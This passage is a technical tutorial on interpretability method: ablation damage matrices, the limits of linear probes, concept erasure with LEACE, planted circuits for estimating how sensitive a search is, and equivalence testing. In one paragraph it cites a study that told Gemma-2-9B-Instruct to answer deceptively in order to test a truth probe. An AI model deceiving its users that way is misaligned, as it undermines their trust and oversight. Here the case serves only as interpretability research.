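Guest and colleagues showed that a dissociation can also depend on what the network learned and how the researcher damages it. They used a model of general knowledge that links the names, appearance and descriptions of 48 things, including animals, tools and vehicles. They trained 20 copies on each of two similar data sets, damaged them in four ways, and tested whether the copies could still name each item from its appearance. The table shows which category was more impaired.

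| Damage | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No clear difference | Artefacts |
| Adding noise to connections | Animals | Animals |
| Removing units | Animals, slightly | Artefacts, slightly |
| Weakening all connections | Animals | Artefacts |

Lambon Ralph and colleagues had earlier proposed that cutting connections resembles one brain disease and adding noise resembles another, because noise harmed knowledge of animals more than other knowledge and cutting did not. Guest and colleagues found that, with the same architecture throughout, this contrast depended on details of the training data, such as how many features each item had and how many it shared with others.

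In another model, which learned routine sequences of actions, every kind of damage except weakening all the connections had equivalent effects. So the method of damage does not always matter, but a researcher has to try more than one to find out. For a language model, that means building the damage matrix at least twice, for example by replacing activations with zeros and then with activations from other inputs. If the largest losses fall on the diagonal in only one version, that version is weak evidence of a dedicated component.

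### The case for using dissociations

Davies argues that these counterexamples refute a rule few neuropsychologists ever followed, that a double dissociation logically entails separate modules. No experimental result in psychology entails the theory that explains it. Researchers look for the best explanation of all the evidence, and a dissociation can make one theory much more plausible than another.

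One of his examples is a patient, KF. In the 1960s, the leading theory held that information reaches long-term memory only through short-term memory, so damage to short-term memory should impair both. When KF heard two digits, he could repeat only the first, yet he formed new long-term memories normally. Shallice later recalled that he had called this combination theoretically impossible. The finding favoured theories in which information can reach long-term memory by another route. Chater agrees that even a single dissociation like this is strong evidence against a theory that cannot reproduce it.

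Connectionist models have given researchers more explanations to rule out, but these can often be tested in an artificial network. If two domains share a component but one relies on it more heavily, increasing the damage should eventually harm both. In Plaut's network, for example, every word enters through the connections from the letters, so cutting them all would make it impossible to read any word. If the component is dedicated to one domain, performance in the other should survive even when the first has failed completely. Mistral-7B's Chinese neurons come close to passing this test. At 2% removal, the model had almost lost the ability to predict Chinese text, but its predictions of English had hardly changed.

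### When the damage is unselective

Even if removing the belief neurons harms every domain equally, the network may still have a dedicated component for beliefs. In patients, one injury can impair two abilities because their separate systems lie close together in the brain. Similarly, a badly chosen set of units in a network can include parts of separate systems, so removing it can harm several domains at once.

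The removed set might include neurons that every domain needs, such as those that process the question or turn a decision into an answer letter. Suppose that of the 9,175 neurons removed from Mistral-7B in one row of the matrix, 500 are dedicated to one subject and 8,675 serve all subjects. The intact model scores 60% in every subject on four-option questions. Removing only the 500 would lower accuracy by 15 points in their own subject and leave the others unchanged, while removing only the 8,675 would lower it by 30 points in every subject. Removing all 9,175 can lower accuracy by at most 35 points, because guessing scores 25%. The matrix would therefore show losses of 35 points on the diagonal and 30 off it, and a researcher could easily conclude that the set has no specialised part.

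Smaller removals help to avoid this. The researcher can divide the set into groups, for example by layer or by rank, then remove each group separately and record the results in its own row. But removing only part of a component may do no harm, because the remainder is still enough for the task. The researcher can therefore also remove the whole set, mildly enough that the model still performs well above chance, and then restore one group at a time. If restoring a group improves performance only on the belief questions, that group is worth testing separately.

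If superposition is the cause, no division of the set will help, and the researcher has to repeat the matrix with directions as the units.

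## What a probe can and cannot add

The weights of a linear probe define a direction in activation space, so probing is one way to find candidate directions to remove. Researchers also use probes without removing anything, but a probe alone does not establish whether a network has a component for a subject. Some still take a successful probe as evidence that it has one, or a failed probe as evidence that it has none.

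Suppose that a researcher wants to know how a model keeps track of where a character in a story believes an object to be. There are four questions to answer:

1. Do the model's activations contain this information?
2. What form does the information take, and how easily can a simple classifier extract it?
3. Does the model use the information to answer?
4. Is the component that computes it dedicated to other minds?

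A probe can help answer the first two questions. The third requires an intervention, and the fourth requires measuring the effects of interventions in several domains. A probe can read a character's belief from the activations equally well whether it was put there by the general tagging and fetching that Prakash and colleagues traced or by a dedicated component.

### Training and testing a probe

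The researcher might write 3,000 stories in which the character believes that the object is either in a drawer or in a basket. For each story, the researcher records the activation $h$ at one layer and one token, then fits a logistic regression:

$$P(\text{drawer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new stories.

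In Llama-3-8B, $h$ contains 4,096 numbers. A probe with that many weights can fit almost any labelling of 3,000 stories perfectly, even a random one, so its accuracy on the training stories means nothing. Its accuracy on new stories can also mislead. If Anna usually believes the object is in the drawer, the probe can do well by detecting her name. The test stories should therefore use new names, places and wording.

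### Checking a successful probe

A probe might learn the task instead of reading an answer the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorising. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's tag.

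Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. This is not the same as the selective damage in an ablation.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

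All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. A second task is to predict which word in a sentence another word depends on. The same kind of probe does slightly better on the random version of this task (93.0) than on the real one (92.3).

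The control can also change which layer looks most important. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both the linguistic task and the control task.

This also suggests a problem with the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a prompt-based probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the paper, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on random tags comes entirely from the probe. If the activations identify each word clearly, a probe can easily memorise its tag, so low selectivity may reflect the activations as well as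 the probe.

A control is most useful when it matches the shortcut a probe is likely to take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state taken from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, so they had picked up more than position. The average margin was 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

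Voita and Titov (2020) proposed another check, which measures description length, the number of bits needed to send both the probe and the labels. Suppose the sender and receiver both have the activations for 1,000 stories, but only the sender knows the labels. Sending the labels directly takes 1,000 bits if the two labels are equally common. If a small probe takes 150 bits to describe and gives each correct label a probability of 0.9, each label takes another $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits, for a total of about 300. If a larger probe takes 700 bits and gives each correct label a probability of 0.99, the total is about 715. Although the larger probe is more accurate, the smaller one's shorter total is better evidence that the activations hold the answer in an accessible form.

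Ease of extraction matters because the presence of information shows little by itself. A network's activations cannot contain more information about a story than the text does, and the text already determines what the character believes. A powerful enough probe could work out the belief from the words alone. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) report in *Amnesic Probing* that Pimentel and colleagues used this kind of argument to propose ease of extraction, rather than presence, as the criterion.

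Researchers should also train the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Luo and colleagues could predict an agent's location well from untrained image networks, so a probe's success may not reflect anything the network learned in training. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar result for sparse autoencoders. In several settings, features extracted from language models with randomised weights got about the same interpretability scores as those from trained models.

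### Information that is present but unused

A probe that passes all these checks may still detect information that the network does not use. What a block adds to the residual stream can remain there after it stops being useful. A property can also be decodable because it correlates with something else that the network needs. Ravichander and colleagues (2020), cited by Elazar and colleagues, found that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

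A probe can easily decode a domain from its vocabulary. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe using the full activations of Chameleon-7B could distinguish two tasks at every layer because they used different words, so its accuracy did not show which layer mattered. Intervening along a single axis, however, had its largest effect at the model's sixth layer. Armstrong and colleagues' probes, which decoded academic subjects with above 85% accuracy, could also have relied on vocabulary.

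In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tested whether small transformers use the information that probes can read from them. The models had two layers with one attention head each, and learned to complete sequences such as "([{}])", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed one. Probes could estimate each position's nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth in the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions that the depth probe used did not reduce the models' accuracy, but preventing the second layer from attending to the matching bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

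When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to the attention calculation rather than on the residual stream, they found that the decoded depth directions help determine where the second layer attends. The ablation therefore showed only that the models could manage without these directions in the residual stream, not that they never use them.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they told to answer questions about factual statements deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to divide the activations into 16,384 directions, then ranked these once by how closely they aligned with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 directions were in the top 200 of both rankings, though chance would give about two.

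Removing 16 directions that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that only the probe ranked highly changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Some of the gap between the first two is to be expected, because the researchers had selected the shared directions for their estimated effect on the answer. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, where the figures were 12.2% and 8.5%. The directions specific to the probe still mattered much more than random ones, so the model makes some use of them. But the experiment shows that a direction's weight in the probe is a poor guide to its importance for the model.

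### When a probe fails

A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researcher may have probed the wrong layer or token. In the story about drinks, the last token at layer 40 held only a pointer to the drink, so a probe there for the drink's name could fail even though the model was about to answer correctly. A researcher should therefore probe every layer, and several tokens at each.

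The probe may also have too little data. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained probes on a vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles in an image. In the middle layers, the probes could not reliably read the total from the activations corresponding to a single object. But when the researchers copied those activations from an image with two objects into a run on an image with one, the model's answer changed from one to two, so the activations carried causally important information that was hard to decode.

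Each of these probes was trained on activations of 768 numbers from only 750 images, so more data might have improved them. Too little data cannot fully explain their lower accuracy, because probes trained on the same number of images exceeded 90% in the final layers. Copying the object's activations in those layers no longer changed the answer. Huang and Chang think the middle layers may hold a rough trace of the count, which attention passes to the token that produces the answer.

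Another possible cause is that the inputs never require reasoning in the domain. If the question after a story is about the drawer's colour, the model may never work out where the character thinks the object is. If every character sees every move, beliefs always match reality, and a component for false beliefs may stay inactive. A probe for beliefs could even succeed then by reading the object's true location.

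Finally, the classifier may be too weak. Suppose an object moves once between a basket and a drawer. Let $a$ be 1 if the object is now in the drawer and 0 if in the basket, and let $b$ be 1 if the character missed the move and 0 if the character saw it. The character believes the object is in the drawer when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1 (exclusive-or). Suppose also that the network stores $a$ and $b$ along two separate directions, so that a linear probe can read either one perfectly.

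| Object is now in | Character saw the move | $a$ | $b$ | Character believes it is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Yes | 1 | 0 | Drawer |
| Drawer | No | 1 | 1 | Basket |
| Basket | Yes | 0 | 0 | Basket |
| Basket | No | 0 | 1 | Drawer |

If the four cases are equally common, the average of $(a, b)$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$ for each belief. *LEACE* (2023) proves that when two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the activations. This holds for any convex loss, including the loss used in logistic regression. The best logistic regression therefore gives both answers a probability of 50% on every story and has 50% accuracy. A line drawn by hand can classify three of the four cases correctly, but no line can classify all four.

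A probe with two hidden units can reach 100%. It computes

$$u_1 = \max(0,\, a + b), \qquad u_2 = \max(0,\, a + b - 1), \qquad \text{output} = u_1 - 2u_2$$

Suppose a network encodes two facts as bits, and a probe reads them and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The probe has done the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network. It would do just as well if the network never combined the two facts, and a similar probe could learn any other rule for combining them.

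To find out whether the network computes the belief, the researcher can try a linear probe at each later layer. If the probe fails at layer 10 and reaches 100% accuracy at layer 15, the layers in between have probably combined the two facts. If the probe fails at every layer, the network may still combine them in a form that the probe cannot read. The researcher can then reverse $b$ alone in the activations and check whether the model's answer switches between drawer and basket as it should.

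### Removing what the probe reads

Elazar and colleagues combined probing with intervention in a method called amnesic probing. If a network uses some property, removing that property from its activations should make its predictions worse. They applied the method to BERT, a language model from 2018, in five steps:

1. Train a linear probe to confirm that the activations contain the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
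3. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and measure how well it predicts words.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations for comparison.
5. Give the model the correct labels for the property, retrain its output layer, and check whether performance recovers.

Across six properties, how accurately a probe detected a property was almost unrelated to how much the model depended on it. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly in a version of the task where it could see the word. Removing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the last layer lowered this to 61.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 89.7%. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not lower accuracy, although probes could detect where phrases start with 85% accuracy and where they end with 83%.

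The result for phrase boundaries holds only for the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed boundary information from earlier layers, word prediction worsened most around layers 5 to 7. Testing only the last layer therefore would not have justified a conclusion about the whole network.

The original erasure method also removes much more than the property it targets. Elazar and colleagues removed 738 directions from activations of only 768 numbers to erase grammatical dependency labels, such as subject and object. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment with that method and two more precise ones in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025). For each label, mean projection removes the single direction from the average activation of all other words to the average for words with that label. The table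 gives word-prediction accuracy after erasure, with accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets. The intact model scored 94.1%.

| Erasure method | Dependency labels | Fine-grained parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

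For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property with repeated probes, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses these two properties. With both newer methods, removing each of the three properties did more damage than removing random directions, but the effects were much smaller. Erasing dependency labels lowered performance by 7 points with LEACE, compared with 85 with repeated probes.

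### What linear erasure leaves behind

LEACE is short for least-squares concept erasure. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then removes the directions that correlate with the property, and finally undoes the rescaling:

$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $W$ rescales the activations, $P$ keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. After this change, the average activation is the same for every value of the property. *LEACE* proves that this is the smallest change, by average squared distance, that stops a linear predictor from achieving a lower loss than a constant guess.

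The exclusive-or example shows that this guarantee can mean little for a deep network. The two beliefs already have the same average activation, so LEACE leaves the activations unchanged, and later layers can still compute the belief from $a$ and $b$. The researcher would find no loss of accuracy and might wrongly conclude that the model does not use the character's belief.

Even a linear score can retain information after erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank classes differently when their averages are equal. Suppose a direction's activation is always 0 when the character believes the object is in the basket. When the character believes it is in the drawer, the activation is 1 in three-quarters of stories and −3 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. Yet a rule that answers "drawer" whenever the activation exceeds 0.5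 is right in 87.5% of stories if the two beliefs are equally common. Logistic regression would miss this rule because the loss on the stories at −3 would be too large.

Later layers can also rebuild what a researcher has erased. When Elazar and colleagues left the input words visible but removed information about broad parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. To rule this out, a researcher can erase the property at every layer in turn, as *LEACE* proposes, and train new probes to check that it stays erased.

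Erasure can also remove too much. In most stories, a character's belief about where an object is correlates with where it really is, so removing one may damage the other. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by Kumar and colleagues (2022) that most of the effect of such interventions may come from damage to correlated properties. The comparison with random directions cannot rule this out, because random directions rarely correlate with any particular property.

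The fifth step of amnesic probing only partly addresses the objection. With mean projection and LEACE, performance recovered to about 97% once the model received the correct labels. The intact model scored 94.1%, so the retraining must have done more than restore what the erasure removed. A better safeguard is to balance the stories so that the character's belief is unrelated to the object's true location, and train a separate probe to check that the location survives the erasure.

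Canby and colleagues measured both problems in BERT, using sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. They trained separate probes to check how fully each intervention changed the subject's grammatical number (singular or plural) and how well it preserved that of a nearby noun. In the last layer, two methods that erase linear information scored about 0.3 out of 1 for changing the subject's number and 0.78 for preserving the other noun's. Another method, which uses the same kind of classifiers but pushes the activation towards the opposite grammatical number, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

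Erasure scores low partly because it is unclear what a probe should predict once a researcher has erased the subject's grammatical number, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. An activation pushed towards "plural" is easier to check. But no method was reliable in every layer. In layers 1 to 9, nonlinear interventions worked better than linear ones, which suggests that linear probes and linear erasure could miss more there.

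To test a claim about dedicated components, the researcher also has to measure the damage in other domains. Erasing the direction for a character's belief adds one row to the damage matrix, with the losses on false-belief stories, outdated photographs and arithmetic. Erasing the information that a question is about biology tests whether the model uses that topic label, but the model could ignore the label and still have a component that only biology questions need.

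### Combining the two results

The table assumes that the researcher probed and ablated the same units, and that both experiments included the controls described above.

| | Ablation harms the domain and little else | Ablation does no selective harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Probe succeeds** | Good evidence of a dedicated component. The probe also suggests what information it carries, though the network may depend on something correlated with that information. | The information is present. It may be a by-product, serve several domains, have a backup or survive the ablation in another form. This is weak evidence against a dedicated component in these units. |
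| **Probe fails** | Still good evidence of a dedicated component. The units may hold an ingredient of the answer, switch on another computation or store the information in a form that the probe cannot read. | Consistent with there being no dedicated component in these units, but also with a weak probe, the wrong layer or inputs that never exercise the domain. |

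## Estimating how often the test would miss a real component

A failed search is stronger evidence against a dedicated component when the test's sensitivity is higher. Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects such a component when one exists, and researchers can estimate it by running the same search on networks built to contain one.

### What a null result is worth

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that a component exists. Let $s$ be the sensitivity, and let $f$ be the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test reports a component in a network that has none. After a null result, the probability that a component exists is

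$$P(\text{component} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

If the component has a 50% chance of existing before the test and the false-alarm rate is 5%, a null result from a test with 90% sensitivity lowers that chance to $0.1/(0.1 + 0.95)$, or about 10%. If the sensitivity is 30%, a null result lowers it only to $0.7/(0.7 + 0.95)$, or about 42%.

| Sensitivity | Probability after a null, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
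|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| 60% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| 30% | 16% | 42% | 75% |
| 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If the test has 5% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, it reports a component equally often whether or not one exists, so a null result is no evidence either way. The false-alarm rate matters much less than sensitivity here. If the odds are even before the test and sensitivity is 90%, increasing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 20% raises the probability that a component exists after a null result only from 10% to 11%.

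A search is more sensitive to components that have a larger effect on accuracy. For example, it might find 19 of 20 components whose removal lowers accuracy by 40 points, but only 6 of 20 whose removal lowers it by 20 points. A null result would then be good evidence against a component with the larger effect, but weak evidence against one with the smaller effect.

### Building networks with a known component

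Researchers can get a network with known structure by writing it as a program. Tracr (2023) compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows in advance what each part does. InterpBench (2024) is a collection of small transformers that contain specified circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, describe these models as semi-synthetic and caution that they lack the full complexity of mechanisms that form in pretraining.

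Gradient routing can put a component into a network that otherwise learns normally. The researcher blocks part of the training update so that examples from one domain change only the weights of chosen units. For instance, text about an invented card game could update only 500 chosen MLP neurons, while all other text updates the whole network. The researcher can choose the component's size and which layers it occupies.

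Before testing the search, the researcher should ablate the planted units directly and check that the damage meets the thresholds $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If removing all 500 neurons lowers the score on card-game questions by only 3 points, the network has no dedicated component to find, perhaps because other units learned the game too.

The researcher then repeats the search that produced the null result, using the same ranking, number of units, replacement activations and thresholds, but not the known locations of the planted units. The search succeeds if the set it selects meets both thresholds on new questions, even if that set doesn't exactly match the planted units. Running the search on networks trained without a planted component gives the false-alarm rate.

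Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the true miss rate is $m$, the probability of finding all of $n$ independently planted components is $(1-m)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the miss rate, with 95% confidence:

$$m_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Finding 20 out of 20 therefore allows a miss rate of up to 14%. Finding 5 out of 5 allows up to 45%, and bringing the bound down to 5% takes 59 successes without a miss. The formula also assumes independent trials, so 20 nearly identical networks with the same planted domain would support a weaker conclusion.

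### How well current methods recover planted circuits

Published results on planted circuits show that some common methods perform badly, although most of them don't measure sensitivity. For *MIB*, researchers trained a model to complete the sentences about Mary and John using a known circuit, then tested how well different methods ranked the circuit's connections. The score is the probability that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it.

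| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Attribution scores for connections, averaged over several steps between two activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution scores for connections, with average activations as replacements | 0.78 |
| Learning which connections the model can do without | 0.74 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Attribution scores for whole heads and blocks | 0.30 |
| Patching each connection separately and measuring the effect exactly | 0.28 |

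Exact patching did worse than random ranking. *MIB* suggests two possible reasons: the method is slow, so the researchers used fewer examples, and the effect of changing one connection may not predict the effect of changing many together. Differences among the best methods may not mean much, since a random ranking should score 0.5 on average and the one tested scored 0.44.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports later results from a competition based on the same benchmark. Three teams entered eight new methods for finding circuits, but the paper gives no score on the planted circuit for any of them, so 0.81 is still the highest such score in either paper.

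A method that scores 0.81 can find most of a component or none of it. Suppose a planted circuit makes up 1% of a network's connections, and a researcher removes the top-ranked 10% of connections. If 81% of the circuit ranks above everything else and the remaining 19% ranks at the very bottom, the score is 0.81 and the researcher removes 81% of the circuit. If the whole circuit instead ranks just below the top 19% of other connections, the score is still 0.81, but the researcher removes none of the circuit.

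Testing a search method on one planted circuit is also not enough. Geng and colleagues ran four search methods on ten InterpBench models, 30 times each, and measured how often the resulting circuits gave the same answers as the intact model. With basic attribution scores, average agreement was above 95% in eight of the models but only 59% and 26% in the other two. Someone who tested this method on only one of the eight would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

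Agreement with the model's answers doesn't show that a search has found the right units, either. In nine of the ten models, circuits from a more refined attribution method agreed with the intact model more often than the planted circuit did, and in the tenth both agreed perfectly. All the circuits for a given model were the same size, so those with higher agreement must have left out part of the planted one. A study of sensitivity should therefore measure damage to the planted function as well as the recovered circuit's agreement with the model.

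### Are planted components easier to find?

A component that forms during training may be harder to find than one that a researcher plants. Researchers usually give a planted component a clear boundary, while training can spread a function over many layers, store it in neurons that also serve other functions, and create backups for it. Sensitivity measured on planted components would then overestimate the test's sensitivity to natural ones.

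Geng and colleagues have some evidence for this. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same search method, and checked whether the circuit that reproduced the model's answers less well on new prompts had the better score on the usual faithfulness measure.

| Replacement for activations outside the circuit | Wrong choices, four tasks in pretrained language models | Wrong choices, ten InterpBench models |
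|---|---|---|
| Values from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

The score was less reliable in the pretrained models for every replacement tested. The planted circuits may not be the reason, because the tasks and the candidate circuits also differed between the two groups. The experiment also measured only how well the score chooses between two circuits, and a search can go wrong in other ways.

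Natural components also differ in how easy they are to detect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an experiment that ranked neurons by activation multiplied by gradient and removed those selective for Chinese or English. Removing the Chinese neurons harmed Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but removing the English neurons harmed English significantly more than Chinese in only five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that damage to English built up more slowly than damage to Chinese or Spanish as they removed more neurons. A search that finds neurons for Chinese may therefore still miss those for English.

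Some components may be much larger than the sets of neurons that researchers usually remove. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) describes an experiment on "archetypes", general patterns such as a tipping point that can occur in texts on many topics. For each archetype, the experimenters silenced between 40,000 and 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the model's total. The model could then no longer name that archetype in a text but could still name the topic. Silencing a topic's neurons had the opposite effect. Very few of these neurons served only one archetype or topic. A survey of single neurons or a search limited to 500 neurons would probably have missed these sets.

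Researchers can partly answer the objection by planting components that are harder to find, such as ones along directions that overlap with another domain's, in neurons that also do other work, or with a backup that only a joint ablation would expose. If the search misses even easy components, its null result is weak evidence that no component exists. If it finds them, researchers should still allow for lower sensitivity to natural ones. Suppose the search finds 90% of planted components but would find only 45% of natural ones. If a component was as likely as not before the search, a null result leaves a 37% chance that one exists, compared with 10% if the search found natural components as often as planted ones.

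### No significant effect is not the same as a small effect

Sensitivity also depends on how precisely the researcher measures the damage. Of Armstrong and colleagues' 150 mathematical problems, the intact Llama model solved 37.3%. If each of two conditions is tested on a separate set of $n$ questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.373 \times 0.627}{150}} \approx 0.056$$

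The two conditions must therefore differ by $1.96 \times 5.6$, or about 11 points, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. If an ablation truly lowers performance by 8 points, the experiment would give a significant result only about 30% of the time. In the other 70% of experiments, the researcher would report no significant effect, even though the true loss exceeds the 5 points allowed by $\beta$ in the earlier examples.

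Testing the network on the same questions with and without the ablation usually gives a more precise estimate, because only the answers that change affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose an ablation turns 9 of 150 answers from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The net loss is 3 questions, or 2 percentage points, with a standard error of $\sqrt{15 - 3^2/150}/150$, or 2.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 3 points to a loss of 7.

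To show that an effect is small, the researcher needs an equivalence test. The researcher decides before the experiment how large an effect would matter, then checks whether the data rule out effects of that size. The standard version uses two one-sided tests, one against a gain and one against a loss of the chosen size. When only losses matter, one test is enough. In the example, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is $2 + 1.645 \times 2.6$, or about 6 points. This rules out a loss of 20 points, so the ablated set is not a dedicated component if $\alpha$ is set at 20, but it doesn't rule out a loss of 5 points.

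Significance and smallness are separate questions, as these hypothetical results show:

| 95% interval for the loss, in points | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be below 20 points? |
|---|---|---|
| −3 to 7 | No | Yes |
| −5 to 30 | No | No |
| 2 to 8 | Yes | Yes |
| 22 to 40 | Yes | No |

Only the results in the first and third rows count against a dedicated component. The result in the second row is inconclusive, but researchers could easily report it as a null. The same caution applies to the English neurons in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, which used 44 sentences per language. The interval included zero in 12 models, but this would show that the English effect is small only if the upper end of the interval were also low.

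A claim that a component exists also requires an equivalence test, because the damage to every other domain has to be at most $\beta$. Suppose the true loss in another domain is zero, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 5 points. At 37% accuracy, the researcher needs about 1,150 questions per condition if each condition uses different questions. If both use the same questions and the ablation changes a tenth of the answers, about 250 are enough.

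### Certified intervention results

These calculations assume that the researcher decided in advance how many questions to use. But researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when the answer seems clear, which makes an ordinary confidence interval too narrow. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes a method that accounts for this kind of early stopping.

The researcher first declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score between 0 and 1 for each run. The target is the average score over all those inputs and interventions. If the researcher fixes the number of runs $n$ in advance, the average lies within

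$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the observed value with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 150 runs and 95% confidence, this is 11 points. To keep the guarantee when checking after every run, Asiaee replaces $\delta$ with $6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. These smaller allowances add up to $\delta$ over any number of runs, but the margin after 150 runs grows to 22 points.

Asiaee therefore also uses a tighter method based on betting. For each possible value of the average, the researcher tracks the winnings of an imaginary gambler who bets against that value. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the researcher rules out any value where the gambler reaches that total. The margin shrinks quickly when the scores vary little. In a comparison of two simplified image networks, the difference was 3.3 points, with a margin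 of 6.7 points under the simpler method and 1.6 under betting.

This could help a researcher show that an ablation does little harm. If the score is 1 when the ablation turns a correct answer into a wrong one and 0 otherwise, an upper bound on the average score is also an upper bound on the net loss of accuracy. In one of Asiaee's tests, the simplified network was identical to the original, so the two never disagreed. Certifying a disagreement rate of at most 5% took 4,172 runs with the simpler method and 125 with betting. Certifying the same bound for an ablation with no effect should take about as many runs with each method.

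The certificate covers only the interventions the researcher declared. Asiaee swapped internal activations between inputs and measured how often a simplified network still gave the same answer as the original. One simplified network matched the original 98.4% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee also says the method cannot show whether the chosen score captures the mechanism of interest.

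A bound on the average effect of random ablations can also miss a dedicated component. Suppose a researcher ablates random sets of 500 neurons and certifies that performance drops by at most 1 point on average, counting gains as zero. Up to 2.5% of all possible sets could still lower performance by 40 points or more, since 2.5% of 40 points is 1 point. That is an enormous number of sets, and a dedicated component could be among them. It is more useful to certify a separate bound for each set that a search has selected. If there are 100 such sets, the researcher can divide the permitted 5% chance of error among them, so that all the bounds hold at once with 95% confidence.

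### Listing every feature

Instead of searching for a component, a researcher might try to list everything that a layer represents. A sparse autoencoder gives such a list, for example 16,384 directions, which researchers call features. If none of them is specific to beliefs, it is tempting to conclude that the layer contains nothing specific to beliefs. But the conclusion holds only if the list is complete. The autoencoder writes each activation as

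$$h = b + Dz + e$$

where $z$ holds the strengths of the features, $D$ their directions, $b$ a constant and $e$ the part that the autoencoder fails to explain. To ablate a feature cleanly, Lamsiyah and colleagues keep $e$ and change only $z$, so that the autoencoder's own errors don't affect the result. Anything stored in $e$ then stays in the network, as it would have in Li and Subramani's experiment, where the remainder was large in some layers.

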